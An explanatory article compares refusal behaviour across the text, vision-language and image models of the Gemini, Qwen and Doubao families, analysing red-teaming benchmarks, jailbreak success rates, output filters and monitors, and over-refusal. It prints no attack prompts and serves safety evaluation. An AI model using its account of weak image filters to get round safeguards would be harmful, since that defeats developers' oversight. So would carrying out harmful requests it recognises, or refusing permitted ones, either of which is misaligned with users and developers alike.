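# Why Safety Behaviour Differs Between Text, Vision-Language and Image-Generation Models of the Same Family

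## What does it mean for one model family to have different safety behaviour?

A *model family* is a group of models that one developer releases under a shared name or builds on a shared base. Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao each include models that write text, models that read pictures and models that make them. A model's *safety behaviour* is which requests it carries out, which it refuses and which it answers in softened form. Within a family, this behaviour often changes with the *modality*, the form in which a model takes in or produces information. For example, an image model may carry out a request that the chat model in its family refuses, or block a harmless one that the chat model would answer.

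Two models in the same family can differ in safety behaviour, and how odd that is depends on what the models have in common. In some families the public evidence shows little more than a shared name, while in others one model contains a complete copy of the other.

### The kinds of model

A *language model* reads text and writes text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example, a tenant might paste in a lease and ask how much notice to give.

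A *vision-language model* reads images and text and answers in text. For example, someone can photograph a washing label and ask which programme to choose. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL is a typical case, and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its three parts. An image encoder splits the picture into patches 14 pixels wide and turns them into numerical features. A connector, in this case a small two-layer network, converts those features into vectors of the same size as the vectors that represent words. The *backbone*, the language model on which the developers built the system, then reads the image and word vectors in a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a paper on how such models use pictures, describes an image patch as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token" (an embedding is the vector that represents a token).

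The architecture doesn't stop the backbone from applying to images whatever it has learned about refusing, but training can change the backbone itself. Qwen2.5-VL's backbone started with the weights (the learned numbers) of the text-only Qwen2.5, and the developers then trained the encoder, connector and backbone together to answer questions about images. After this step, called *visual instruction tuning*, the backbone is no longer quite the same language model.

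A *text-to-image model* makes an image from a written request, such as a request for a birthday invitation with a dinosaur on it. It needs one component to read the request and another to draw the image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model, Qwen-Image, in which the component that reads the request is a 7-billion-parameter copy of Qwen2.5-VL. The system uses the values in this copy's last layer as a summary of the request, without ever having the copy write an answer. It passes those values to a separate 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer, which draws the image.

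The diffusion transformer learns to turn noise into images. During training, the developers blend a compressed image *x*₀ with random noise *x*₁ to get *x*ₜ = *t x*₀ + (1 − *t*) *x*₁, where *t* lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and the summary of the request, and predicts *x*₀ − *x*₁, the direction from the noise to the image. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, follows the predicted direction in small steps and decodes the result into pixels. The training score depends only on how closely the prediction matches *x*₀ − *x*₁, so it doesn't account for whether the request was acceptable.

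Qwen-Image's later training, as the Qwen Team describes it, also aims at quality. The team fine-tuned the model on images that had to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic", then used reinforcement learning, based partly on which of several outputs human annotators chose as best and worst. The team addressed safety earlier, with a filter that removed sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images from the training data. Another filter discarded abnormal captions, including refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image."

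According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), early image generators used text embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Google then showed with Imagen that T5, a large language encoder, made images more faithful to the request. Recent systems use vision-language models to encode the prompt. Neither CLIP nor T5 is a chat assistant trained to refuse requests, so the question of whether an image generator "inherits" refusals from its text encoder only really arises for recent systems.

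A *unified multimodal model* understands and generates both text and images. A user might upload a photograph of a living room, ask what style it is, and then ask for the same room with green walls. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for these models, sorts them by how they generate. Some produce text and image tokens one after another. Janus-Pro, for instance, makes a picture by predicting 576 image tokens in a row. Others refine both kinds of token step by step, as a diffusion model does. Hybrids produce text one token at a time but images by diffusion.

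### Refusal inside the model and outside it

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. To add one, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations in which a forbidden request gets a polite refusal and a permitted one gets help, which makes those answers more probable. Then the model produces its own answers, people or another model score them, and developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of answer that score well. The resulting refusal is ordinary text, generated token by token like any other answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among the safety measures for Gemini 3 Pro.

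The same list includes product-level safety filtering. A filter is a separate program that inspects the request before the model receives it, or the output before the user does. It can block a request that the model itself would have answered. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish *model-level refusal*, in which the model writes that it declines, from *system-level refusal*, in which the surrounding system blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing at all. The two may look much the same to the user, but they need different fixes, since retraining the model does not change a filter that blocks too much. Image generators in particular may have several layers of filters.

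### Three senses of "same family"

Two models can share a brand, a backbone or actual weights. A buyer can learn from a shared brand who sells the models and perhaps which rules apply. Models that share a backbone started from the same language model, but later training may have changed them in different ways. Models that share weights use some of the same parameter values.

**Doubao and Seedream** share a brand. Doubao is ByteDance's chat assistant and the name of the models behind it; Seedream is the company's line of image models. 快科技's *豆包图像创作模型Seedream 5.0 Pro发布* (2026) reported that ByteDance's cloud business presented the language model Doubao 2.1 Pro and the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro together under the Doubao name in June 2026. The newer Seedream 5.5 became available in the Doubao app on its release in November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动发布豆包图像模型Seedream 5.5*.

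A technical connection between Doubao and Seedream is harder to establish. ByteDance Seed's *Seedream 4.0* (2025) describes a diffusion transformer preceded by a vision-language model derived from the team's own Seed1.5-VL. The vision-language model rewrites the user's prompt, identifies the type of task and chooses the image's proportions. It could in principle detect a harmful request, but the description does not show that it shares anything with the Doubao chat model. For the next generation, ByteDance Seed's *Deeper Thinking, More Accurate Generation* (2026) advertises a "unified multimodal architecture" without naming a shared language model, and ByteDance Seed's *Beyond Generation, It Understands Design* (2026), which announces Seedream 5.0 Pro, covers what the model can draw and edit. On this evidence, Doubao and Seedream are a family by brand, and any closer connection is a guess.

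**Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Image** are closer relatives. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes the image model, better known as Nano Banana Pro, as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and refers readers to the other card for architecture and training data. Yet Gemini 3 Pro outputs only text. Google must have added something to get pictures out of it, whether more training, an image decoder or both, and the two cards leave open what that was and how many weights the models still have in common. A shared backbone is the natural reading of "based on". The cards also list the same six safety policies. (The image line has newer members by now, among them Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, the subject of Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* page.)

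Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen-Image share weights, and the developers have documented which ones. Qwen-Image contains a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights the team left unchanged while training the drawing network. About a quarter of Qwen-Image's parameters are therefore identical to Qwen2.5-VL's. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement a generation later, with a frozen Qwen3-VL.

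Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen-Image can differ in safety behaviour despite their shared part, because Qwen-Image uses that part only to process the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL it also generates text, which is how a language model refuses. The shared part's last layer may well carry information that a request is harmful, but the drawing network would still have to learn to act on that information, and the training described above does not obviously teach it to.

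These distinctions matter when reading experiments because one label can cover two models. Lee and colleagues use "Gemini-2.5" to refer to Gemini 2.5 Pro in text tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in image tasks. For Qwen, they used Qwen2.5-VL to write and Qwen-Image to make pictures, since Qwen-Image does not produce text answers. They accessed GPT-5 through a single interface, from which one cannot tell how many models are involved. A gap between text and image results under one label could therefore come from the modality or from comparing a large model with a smaller one.

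### Two errors, and why one number cannot capture both

*Over-refusal* is refusing a request that the developer's rules allow. *Under-refusal* is carrying out a request that the rules forbid. A model that correctly applies a very strict rule therefore commits neither error, even if users find it frustrating.

Only a test that includes harmless requests can detect over-refusal. Two models might each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests, while one refuses 2 of 100 harmless requests and the other refuses 60. A test with only harmful requests would score them equally, and it would give a higher score to a program that refused everything. Google DeepMind therefore evaluates "unjustified refusals" separately for Gemini 3 Pro, using borderline prompts that the model should answer.

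Researchers mostly measure under-refusal by the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful test requests that produce a harmful output. The requests may be disguised, but many are plain. Lee and colleagues computed the rate by having three AI models judge each output and averaging the verdicts. The judges' average risk ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of human annotators.

A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing. It may give a *sanitised output*, which answers the request with the harmful element removed or softened, or it may be too weak to do what the user wanted. The small unified model Show-o seems to be an example of weakness. Its attack success rate on harmful requests presented as images was 0.0%, lower than GPT-5's. But its average risk rating was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1. Show-o was apparently giving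 harmless answers instead of refusing, probably because it could not make out the requests.

### A threshold and a separation

A simple model from signal detection theory, the study of decisions under noise, keeps the two errors apart. Imagine that the system gives every request a harm score and refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold *c*. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Those of harmful requests follow one with mean *d* and the same variance. The separation *d* measures how well the system tells the two kinds apart, and *c* measures how readily it refuses. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, then

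over-refusal = 1 − Φ(*c*)

under-refusal = Φ(*c* − *d*)

| Separation *d* | Threshold *c* | Over-refusal | Under-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

With the separation fixed at 2, moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. With a separation of 1, even the balanced threshold leaves both error rates at 30.9%, nearly double the balanced rates at a separation of 2. So if a family's chat model over-refuses and its image model under-refuses, it is natural to suspect that they have different thresholds. If one model makes more of both errors, it is probably worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and no adjustment of its threshold will bring both error rates down to the other model's level.

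The equations also show that a test with only harmful requests cannot determine *c* and *d* separately. An under-refusal rate of 2.3% tells us only that *d* − *c* is 2. The separation could be 2 with a threshold of 0, in which case the system refuses half of all harmless requests, or 4 with a threshold of 2, in which case it refuses only 2.3% of them. With both error rates, one can solve for *c* and *d*.

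How much each type of error matters in practice depends on what share of requests is harmful. If 1 in 100 is harmful and the system uses the balanced setting in the table's top row, then out of 10,000 requests it would refuse about 84 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,570 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 95% of its refusals would be mistakes, even though its error rate is the same for both kinds of request.

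In this model, the threshold can appear to change without anyone having decided to change it. If putting a request into an image lowers every harm score by 1 while the cut-off stays at 1, harmless requests average −1 and harmful ones 1. This gives 2.3% over-refusal and 50% under-refusal, the same rates as if the developer had raised the threshold to 2. Researchers therefore have to read the rules or look inside the model to distinguish a more permissive policy from a shift in how the model represents its input, because both can produce the same error rates.

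How well a system separates harmful from harmless requests also depends on the test. Harmless requests that mention weapons or nudity are harder to distinguish from harmful ones than requests for cake recipes are, and a harder set of prompts will make any system look less discriminating. A fair comparison of modalities therefore needs prompts of equal difficulty. Lee and colleagues partly achieved this by deriving several tasks from one description of the unsafe result, so that a text-to-image request and an image-editing request ask for the same picture. But they wrote separate descriptions for image outputs (781) and text outputs (1,226), so their comparison between the two output types is less closely matched than their comparisons within each. All of their scenarios are harmful, so their attack success rates measure only under-refusal.

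## How large are the differences within a family?

In Lee and colleagues' tests on the UniSAFE benchmark, GPT-5 produced harmful text for 6.2% of harmful written requests and harmful pictures for 26.4% of harmful picture requests. The gap was narrower for Gemini 2.5, which produced harmful text for 36.4% of written requests and harmful pictures for 44.0% of picture requests. In the Qwen family, Qwen2.5-VL produced harmful text for 48.7% of written requests, and Qwen-Image produced harmful pictures for 73.1% of picture requests.

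Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led by Fudan University, found even wider gaps. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, Google's and ByteDance's image generators scored at least 28 points below the same companies' chat models. Both studies found that the image generator did worse, but the size of the gap is much less certain because it is hard to give a text model and an image model the same test.

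### Seven ways to ask

Lee and colleagues started from short descriptions of harmful results. They turned each of 781 picture descriptions into four tasks: generating the picture from a written request, editing an existing picture, combining two pictures, and reaching the result over four turns of conversation. Each of 1,226 text descriptions became three tasks: a written request, a request presented as an image, and a request that combines an image with text. This gave 6,802 scenarios (4 × 781 + 3 × 1,226). Two experts checked each set of scenarios, with a third to settle disagreements, and removed any that weren't clearly harmful or couldn't plausibly lead to the intended result.

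The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three commercial families and for OmniGen2, an open unified model.

| Output | Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen-Image / Qwen2.5-VL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | From text | 26.4 | 44.0 | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Image | Editing | 29.0 | 51.6 | 57.4 | 44.9 |
| Image | Combining two images | 34.8 | 43.5 | – | 26.1 |
| Image | Editing over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 17.4 |
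| Text | From text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| Text | From an image | 5.5 | 26.5 | 47.3 | 32.8 |
| Text | From an image and text | 12.7 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 34.6 |

(Lee and colleagues' discussion puts GPT-5's text rates below 5%, but none of the three in their own results is that low.)

For the commercial families, the type of output matters more than the type of input. GPT-5's rate for text output doubles to 12.7% when the request combines an image with text, but that is still less than half its lowest rate for image output. Gemini 2.5 is safer when the request arrives as an image than as text. Qwen2.5-VL's three rates are within about five percentage points of each other.

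The gap between text-to-image and text-to-text is also common outside these families. Lee and colleagues tested 12 systems that each handle both tasks under a single name, and 11 did worse on images, most of the open ones by 10 to 17 points. The exception was Nexus-Gen, an open model, which scored 42.6% on images and 43.1% on text (lower is better).

Results on the harder image tasks are more mixed. All four image tasks ask for the same pictures, so their results can be compared fairly. GPT-5 did worse when it had to combine two images (34.8%) than when it worked from text alone (26.4%). Gemini 2.5 did worse at editing, but no worse at combining. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% for a simple request to 17.4% over several turns, well below its rate for text. Its average risk rating on the multi-turn task was 1.29, on a scale where a refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1 and a harmful one 2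 or 3. An average that close to 1 suggests that OmniGen2 mostly produced harmless pictures, probably because it lost track of the instructions rather than because it was more cautious.

### Could the choice of risks explain the gap?

The text and image scores don't cover all the same risks. Six categories, including violence, hate and sexual content, appear in both. The image tests add a category for misuse of copyrighted material and of people's likenesses, while the text tests add cybersecurity, privacy and financial scams. Lee and colleagues give every category equal weight, so a third of each text score comes from risks they didn't test in image output.

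For GPT-5, this can't account for the whole gap. The gap would be smallest if GPT-5 had failed every image request about copyright and likeness and none of the text requests in the three text-only categories. Its average failure rate over the six shared categories would still be 14.1% for images, compared with 9.3% for text.

The others fail the same check. Gemini 2.5 would be at 34.7% for images and 54.6% for text, and the Qwen pair at 68.6% and 73.1%, so the order would reverse in both cases. The assumptions are unrealistically harsh, so these figures do not show that Qwen-Image is the safer of the pair. But the choice of categories could change the results by much more than a gap of under eight points, like Gemini's. Even within a shared category, the text and image scenarios may not be equally hard to recognise as harmful.

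Gemini's results are also harder to interpret because its text and image scores come from different models, both of which helped build the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made most of the input pictures. Lee and colleagues discarded any scenario for which the image model refused to make an input picture. The benchmark therefore contains fewer of the situations that Google's image safeguards catch most readily, which could make Gemini look worse than it would on an independently made test.

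The judges seem to be a smaller worry, although all three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) come from families under test. Each judge's ratings correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of human annotators, and all three ranked the models in the same order as the humans. These correlations compare 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, so they are better evidence for the averages in the table than for any single verdict.

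### Refusing, and answering without doing harm

A low attack success rate can come from refusals or from harmless answers, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of the mix. Let *a* be the attack success rate, *s* the average rating of the harmful outputs (somewhere between 2 and 3) and *r* the share of requests that the system refused. If blocked requests score 0 like any other refusal, then

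average rating = (1 − *r* − *a*) + *a s*

and so

*r* = 1 + *a*(*s* − 1) − average rating.

GPT-5's average rating was 0.47 for text-to-text, which implies that it refused between 59% and 65% of requests. Its average for text-to-image was 0.78, which implies a refusal rate between 48% and 74%. The ranges overlap, so GPT-5 may have refused requests for pictures about as often as requests for text.

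Among the remaining requests, only 15% to 18% of GPT-5's text answers were harmful, compared with at least half of the pictures. Much of its advantage in text thus seems to come from answering without doing harm. One possible reason is that a model can discuss a dangerous subject in general terms and leave out the details that would help someone act on it, whereas a faithful picture of a forbidden scene usually shows the forbidden thing.

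The refusals also came from different sources. In text tasks, GPT-5 mostly wrote its own refusals, while most of Gemini 2.5's were system-level blocks. In image tasks, Lee and colleagues saw only system-level blocks from either family. They suspect that image generation has additional filters, and OpenAI describes one in its safety documentation for the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5. A separate multimodal model, trained to reason about a prompt's intent and content policies, checks all text and images entering the image tool, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. It can stop the process at either point.

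For GPT-5, then, comparing text with images partly means comparing a model trained to refuse with a monitor that blocks. A weaker result for images may come from the monitor missing content it should have blocked, so it doesn't show that the chat model's training failed to carry over to images. Better refusal training for the chat model might not help much.

### Can the models recognise their own harmful outputs?

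Lee and colleagues also asked each model whether its own outputs were unsafe, and compared its verdicts with an external judge's. The *self-awareness score* is the share of outputs on which the two agree:

self-awareness score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*R*(*y*) = *S*(*y*)]

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *R*(*y*) is the judge's verdict on output *y*, *S*(*y*) is the model's own verdict, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Most models scored around 60%. GPT-5 also scored low, despite having the lowest average risk rating of the commercial systems. Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes recognise a harmful request and carry it out anyway.

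That may well be true, but the score is weak evidence for it because it counts both missed harms and false alarms as errors. Across the seven tasks, the judges found about 21% of GPT-5's outputs harmful on average, so a model that called every output safe would score about 79% without recognising any harm. If GPT-5's actual score was close to 60%, it disagreed with the judges on about 40% of outputs. At most 21 of those 40 points could be harmful outputs it missed, and the rest would have to be harmless outputs it called unsafe. A low score for GPT-5 therefore suggests overcaution at least as much as a failure to recognise harm.

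### When a weak model looks safe

Show-o, the small unified model whose harmless answers look like safety, has one of the largest gaps in the benchmark, with 60.6% for text-to-image and 15.5% for text-to-text. Its successor Show-o2, which replaces Microsoft's Phi-1.5 backbone with Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5, scored 65.8% for text-to-image and 54.1% for text-to-text. The gap shrank from 45 points to 12 because the text score got much worse, so Show-o's original gap may not mean that text safety training failed to carry over to images.

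Lee and colleagues suggest that Show-o2 inherited some of its risk from its Qwen backbone, since the Qwen models also scored badly. Greater ability explains at least part of the change. Show-o's average rating for text was 1.19, so it must have refused almost nothing and given mostly harmless answers. Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between attack success rates for text and scores on MMMU, a test of general multimodal knowledge. They list only four models in support, but the pattern makes sense because a model has to understand a harmful request before it can carry it out.

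Differences in capability can distort safety comparisons within a family. If the image generator is capable and the chat model is not, the image generator will look less safe even if neither has any safety training. This problem is probably small for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are capable enough in text. For the smaller open models, it could account for much of the apparent safety gap, whichever model looks safer.

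### Google's and ByteDance's pairs

Ma and colleagues tested chat models and image generators as separate products, so their results are more relevant to a customer choosing within a family. They ran the chat models on five text benchmarks and four that combine images with text, and the image generators on a benchmark called T2ISafety. They mainly report a *safe rate*, the share of outputs that a judge considers safe. For the chat models, a refusal counts as safe.

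| Pair | Text | Images and text | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / Nano Banana Pro | 88.06% | 82.53% | 52% (leaderboard: 60.00%) |
| Doubao 1.8 / Seedream 4.5 | 82.09% | 72.04% | 40% (leaderboard: 47.94%) |

The last column has two figures because Ma and colleagues published two. Their leaderboard lists 60.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 47.94% for Seedream 4.5, but their section on the experiment lists 52% and 40%. The lower figures also appear on their project page, so they seem better to cite. The gap between text and image generation is 28 points for Google and 34 for ByteDance with the higher figures, and 36 and 42 with the lower ones, but its direction is the same.

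The ByteDance row includes results that Ma and colleagues have since dropped from their report. They posted it on 15 January 2026 and replaced it a day later with a second version that leaves out Doubao 1.8, though the project page still lists the model. The only established connection between the two products in the row is their brand.

The smaller differences in the table, between text and images with text, depend heavily on which benchmarks went into the average. BBQ, one of the five text benchmarks, uses multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes to measure bias, and is a poor measure of whether a model will carry out a harmful request. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on it and Doubao 1.8 scored 71%. Without BBQ, their text averages are 85.3% and 84.9%, so the apparent difference between the two chat models almost disappears.

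Leaving out BBQ reverses the apparent effect of images on Qwen3-VL's safety. Its overall averages are 80.19% for text and 83.32% for images with text, which suggests that images make it slightly safer. Without BBQ, where it scored only 45%, its text average is 89.0% and images seem to make it less safe. The low BBQ score may partly reflect how Ma and colleagues chose the questions. They used an open Qwen model to remove easy questions from BBQ and two other text benchmarks, which could have left mainly the ones that Qwen models get wrong. They didn't filter the benchmarks with images this way, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao 1.8 still scored lower with images, which makes their decline a little more believable.

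### Nano Banana Pro softens and Seedream 4.5 blocks

Ma and colleagues describe the two image generators as having different safety strategies. Nano Banana Pro tends to sanitise harmful requests by drawing something milder, though some of its softened pictures kept the harmful point of the request. Seedream 4.5 has what they call a "block-or-leak" profile, in which it either refuses or produces something plainly harmful, often in an exaggerated or abstract style.

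Two further experiments distinguish refusals from safe pictures. One used requests that risk breaking China's rules on generative AI. The other used requests for nudity, violence and hateful imagery, disguised with two published attack methods. One of these methods is much stronger than the other. The attack rows show averages across the three kinds of request.

| Test | Model | Refused | Harmful picture | Safe picture |
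|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules | Nano Banana Pro | 6.4% | 28.0% | 65.6% |
| Chinese rules | Seedream 4.5 | 10.0% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Weaker attack | Nano Banana Pro | 24.3% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Weaker attack | Seedream 4.5 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| Stronger attack | Nano Banana Pro | 18.3% | 27.7% | 54.0% |
| Stronger attack | Seedream 4.5 | 42.0% | 38.3% | 19.7% |

Under the stronger attack, Seedream 4.5 refused more than twice as often as Nano Banana Pro, but about two thirds of the pictures it did make were harmful, compared with one third of Nano Banana Pro's. Under the weaker attack, Nano Banana Pro refused more often.

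Each model blocks requests on some subjects much more often than on others, which the averages don't show. Under the stronger attack, Seedream 4.5 refused 58% of requests for nudity and 57% of those for violence, but only 11% of those for hateful imagery, and 84% of the hateful-imagery requests produced harmful pictures. Nano Banana Pro refused 2% of requests for nudity but 43% of those for hateful imagery. In the test of Chinese rules, Seedream 4.5 again refused more requests for violent or sexually explicit content than Nano Banana Pro did, at 26.3% compared with 6.9%.

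For nudity and violence, Seedream 4.5's blocking worked better. Under the stronger attack, it made harmful pictures in 12% of nudity cases and 19% of violence cases, against 25% for both with Nano Banana Pro. Ma and colleagues treat blocking as the more brittle strategy, partly because a refusal doesn't count towards the safe rate in these two experiments. Had they counted refusals as safe, as they did for text, Seedream 4.5's safe rate under the stronger attack would have been 61.7% instead of 19.7%, and Nano Banana Pro's would have been 72.3%. Most of the gap between the two models would have disappeared, and the rest comes entirely from hateful imagery.

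A safe rate that leaves out refusals is a reasonable measure of whether the user gets an acceptable picture, but a poor one of how much harmful content reaches the user. It also can't be compared with a text score that includes refusals.

### Why attack scores don't compare across modalities

Ma and colleagues also attacked the chat models. In text, GPT-5.2 withstood every attack on only 6% of harmful requests. With images and text together, its safe rate was 97.24%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2% and 75.44%. Gemini 3 Pro did somewhat worse with pictures in the ordinary benchmarks, yet these figures, taken at face value, would mean that adding a picture makes a chat model much safer.

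Scoring explains most of the difference. For text, Ma and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on each of 100 requests, and the model passed a request only if it withstood all 30. For images with text, they scored individual prompts from three fixed collections. Suppose every attack has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. A model would then be safe on 90% of requests if it faced one attack per request, but on only about 4% (0.9³⁰) if it had to withstand 30. Real attacks are not independent, but this difference in scoring can still move a model's result from excellent to terrible when its behaviour has not changed.

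The gap is smaller in average scores, but it remains. Ma and colleagues judged 54.26% of GPT-5.2's responses to the text attacks safe, and 41.17% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The attacks also differed. Some of the text attacks adapted to the model's replies over several turns, and these were the most effective. For images with text, Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the target model repeatedly, because making the images took too long and the results were unstable. They tested the image generators with two attack methods and used another AI judge to decide which pictures were harmful. The text models therefore faced much more persistent attacks, so we can infer little about text as a modality from their lower scores.

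The text figures are also somewhat doubtful. On the project page, GPT-5.2 withstands every attack on 82% of requests and Doubao 1.8 does so on 12%. In the first version of the report, the figures are 6% and 0%. A difference as large as GPT-5.2's must come from a change in the attacks, the scoring or both. These numbers may still be useful for ranking models within one version and one modality, but not for much else.

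A fair comparison would need the same harmful goals, attacker effort and definition of success in each modality. UniSAFE comes closest. It uses the same three judges throughout and the same goals within each type of output, but the goals differ between text and image output.

### Do the models err in opposite directions?

Neither study measures over-refusal, so neither can show whether a family's chat model refuses too much while its image generator refuses too little. Lee and colleagues specified what a model may produce in each category, such as medical or artistic nudity, as well as what it may not, but they tested only harmful requests. Ma and colleagues suggest that over-refusal doesn't explain the difference between the two image generators, since both refused few requests in the test of Chinese rules. But those requests were meant to be risky, so the result doesn't show how often either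 model refuses harmless ones.

In the threshold model introduced earlier, if every harmful output counts as a missed refusal, GPT-5's 6.2% rate for text means that the separation *d* exceeds the threshold *c* by 1.54, and its 26.4% rate for images means that *d* exceeds *c* by only 0.63. These rates give only the difference between *d* and *c*, not the value of either. If the separation for text is 2, for example, three quite different image systems would fit the data.

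| System | Separation *d* | Threshold *c* | Over-refusal | Under-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 0.46 | 32% | 6.2% |
| Images, same separation | 2 | 1.37 | 9% | 26.4% |
| Images, same threshold | 1.09 | 0.46 | 32% | 26.4% |
| Images, much lower separation | 0.5 | −0.13 | 55% | 26.4% |

Only the image system with the same separation as the text system makes the opposite error. The one with the same threshold refuses just as many harmless requests as the text system, and the one with much lower separation does worse on both kinds of error. The ambiguity is real even though the over-refusal rates here are made up and GPT-5's many harmless answers fit the model badly, since the model has no category for an answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful.

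No independent study appears to measure both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, across the text, vision-language and image-generating members of one family, though developers may report such figures in their own documentation. Several recent papers measure both errors in vision-language models alone. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers 17 open models and counts both the harmful requests that succeed and the harmless ones that fail only when an image is attached. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the same models on two tasks and reports that they refused harmful requests less often when locating something in a picture than when answering a question about it. A model's refusals can therefore vary with the task even when the modality stays the same.

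The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that the image generators in these families carry out harmful requests more often than the chat models do. There are exceptions, since Nexus-Gen shows no real gap and Uni-SafeBench, another benchmark for unified models, found one model safer on images than on text. The family name also doesn't predict how an image in the input will affect refusals. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.7% to 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose from 85.6% without an image to between 88% and 99% with one, even when the image was blank.

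## Are the rules really the same for text and images?

OpenAI's and Google's written rules for pictures are mostly no looser than their rules for text. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the image generators' higher rate of harmful outputs, which is that their developers intend it. Where OpenAI's published rules for the two differ, the ones for pictures tend to be stricter, especially for pictures of real people. The main exception is fictional violence, which OpenAI gives its image models considerable freedom to depict.

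### What the rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list what customers may not do with any of its products. Its Model Spec (2025), which it revises every few months, describes how its models should respond. Two other OpenAI documents add rules for images: the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied the launch of image generation in GPT-4o, and *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025).

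| Matter | OpenAI's rule for text | OpenAI's rule for images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No erotica, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts | The same, with extra safeguards against sexual images of real people |
| Violence | No extreme gore, with the same exceptions | Violence generally allowed in art and fiction; no photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts" |
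| Real people | No private or sensitive information about them | No editing a real person's picture without consent; no likeness that could pass as authentic without consent |
| Creative work | No full lyrics of copyrighted songs, no bypassing of paywalls | No use that violates others' rights; no imitation of living artists' styles |

The text column comes from the Model Spec of October 2025. OpenAI has updated it twice since, but its *Model Release Notes* describe the changes as mostly about teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, so these rules probably still apply. Parts of the image column date from 2025 and may have changed.

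The rule on sexual content explicitly covers text, audio and images. OpenAI nearly made it different for text in 2026, when it was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reported that verified adults could have had sexually explicit conversations, while the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video stayed. OpenAI shelved the plan in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). If the plan had gone ahead, a chat model that wrote erotica and an image model that refused to draw it would both have been following the rules.

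The rule for violent images depends partly on photorealism, which has no obvious equivalent in prose. A painting of a battle is usually allowed, but a photorealistic image of the same wounds may not be.

The rules are least clear for copyrighted characters. Suppose a parent wants a famous cartoon mouse on a birthday card. Under the Model Spec, models should respect creators' intellectual property, and the usage policies forbid attempts to infringe it, but neither rule settles whether this card is acceptable. A benchmark that marks the card as a failure therefore reflects its designers' view of copyright as much as OpenAI's.

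Google lists the same policies for its text and image models, but the shared list alone doesn't guarantee that the rules are equally complete for both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) has the same six policies as the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and its image model: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The last of these suggests that Google wrote the list with chat in mind. The list doesn't mention likenesses or copyrighted characters, and it mentions violence only in examples about encouraging it or giving dangerous instructions. A gory battle scene does neither, so it's unclear whether any of the six policies applies. The card also refers to a separate Prohibited Use Policy, which may go further.

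### Harm by instruction and harm by depiction

There are good reasons for the rules to differ. A text usually does harm through what it helps someone do, while a picture can do harm just by existing. A simple expression separates the two:

expected harm = (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*L* + *D*

Here *q*₁ is the chance that someone commits a harmful act with the output, *q*₀ is the chance without it, *L* is the damage the act would do, and *D* is the damage the output does by itself. For bomb-making instructions, *D* is close to zero, so the harm depends almost entirely on whether the answer makes an attack more likely. For a fake nude of a classmate, *D* is nearly all of the harm, because the classmate suffers when the picture circulates, regardless of what anyone does next.

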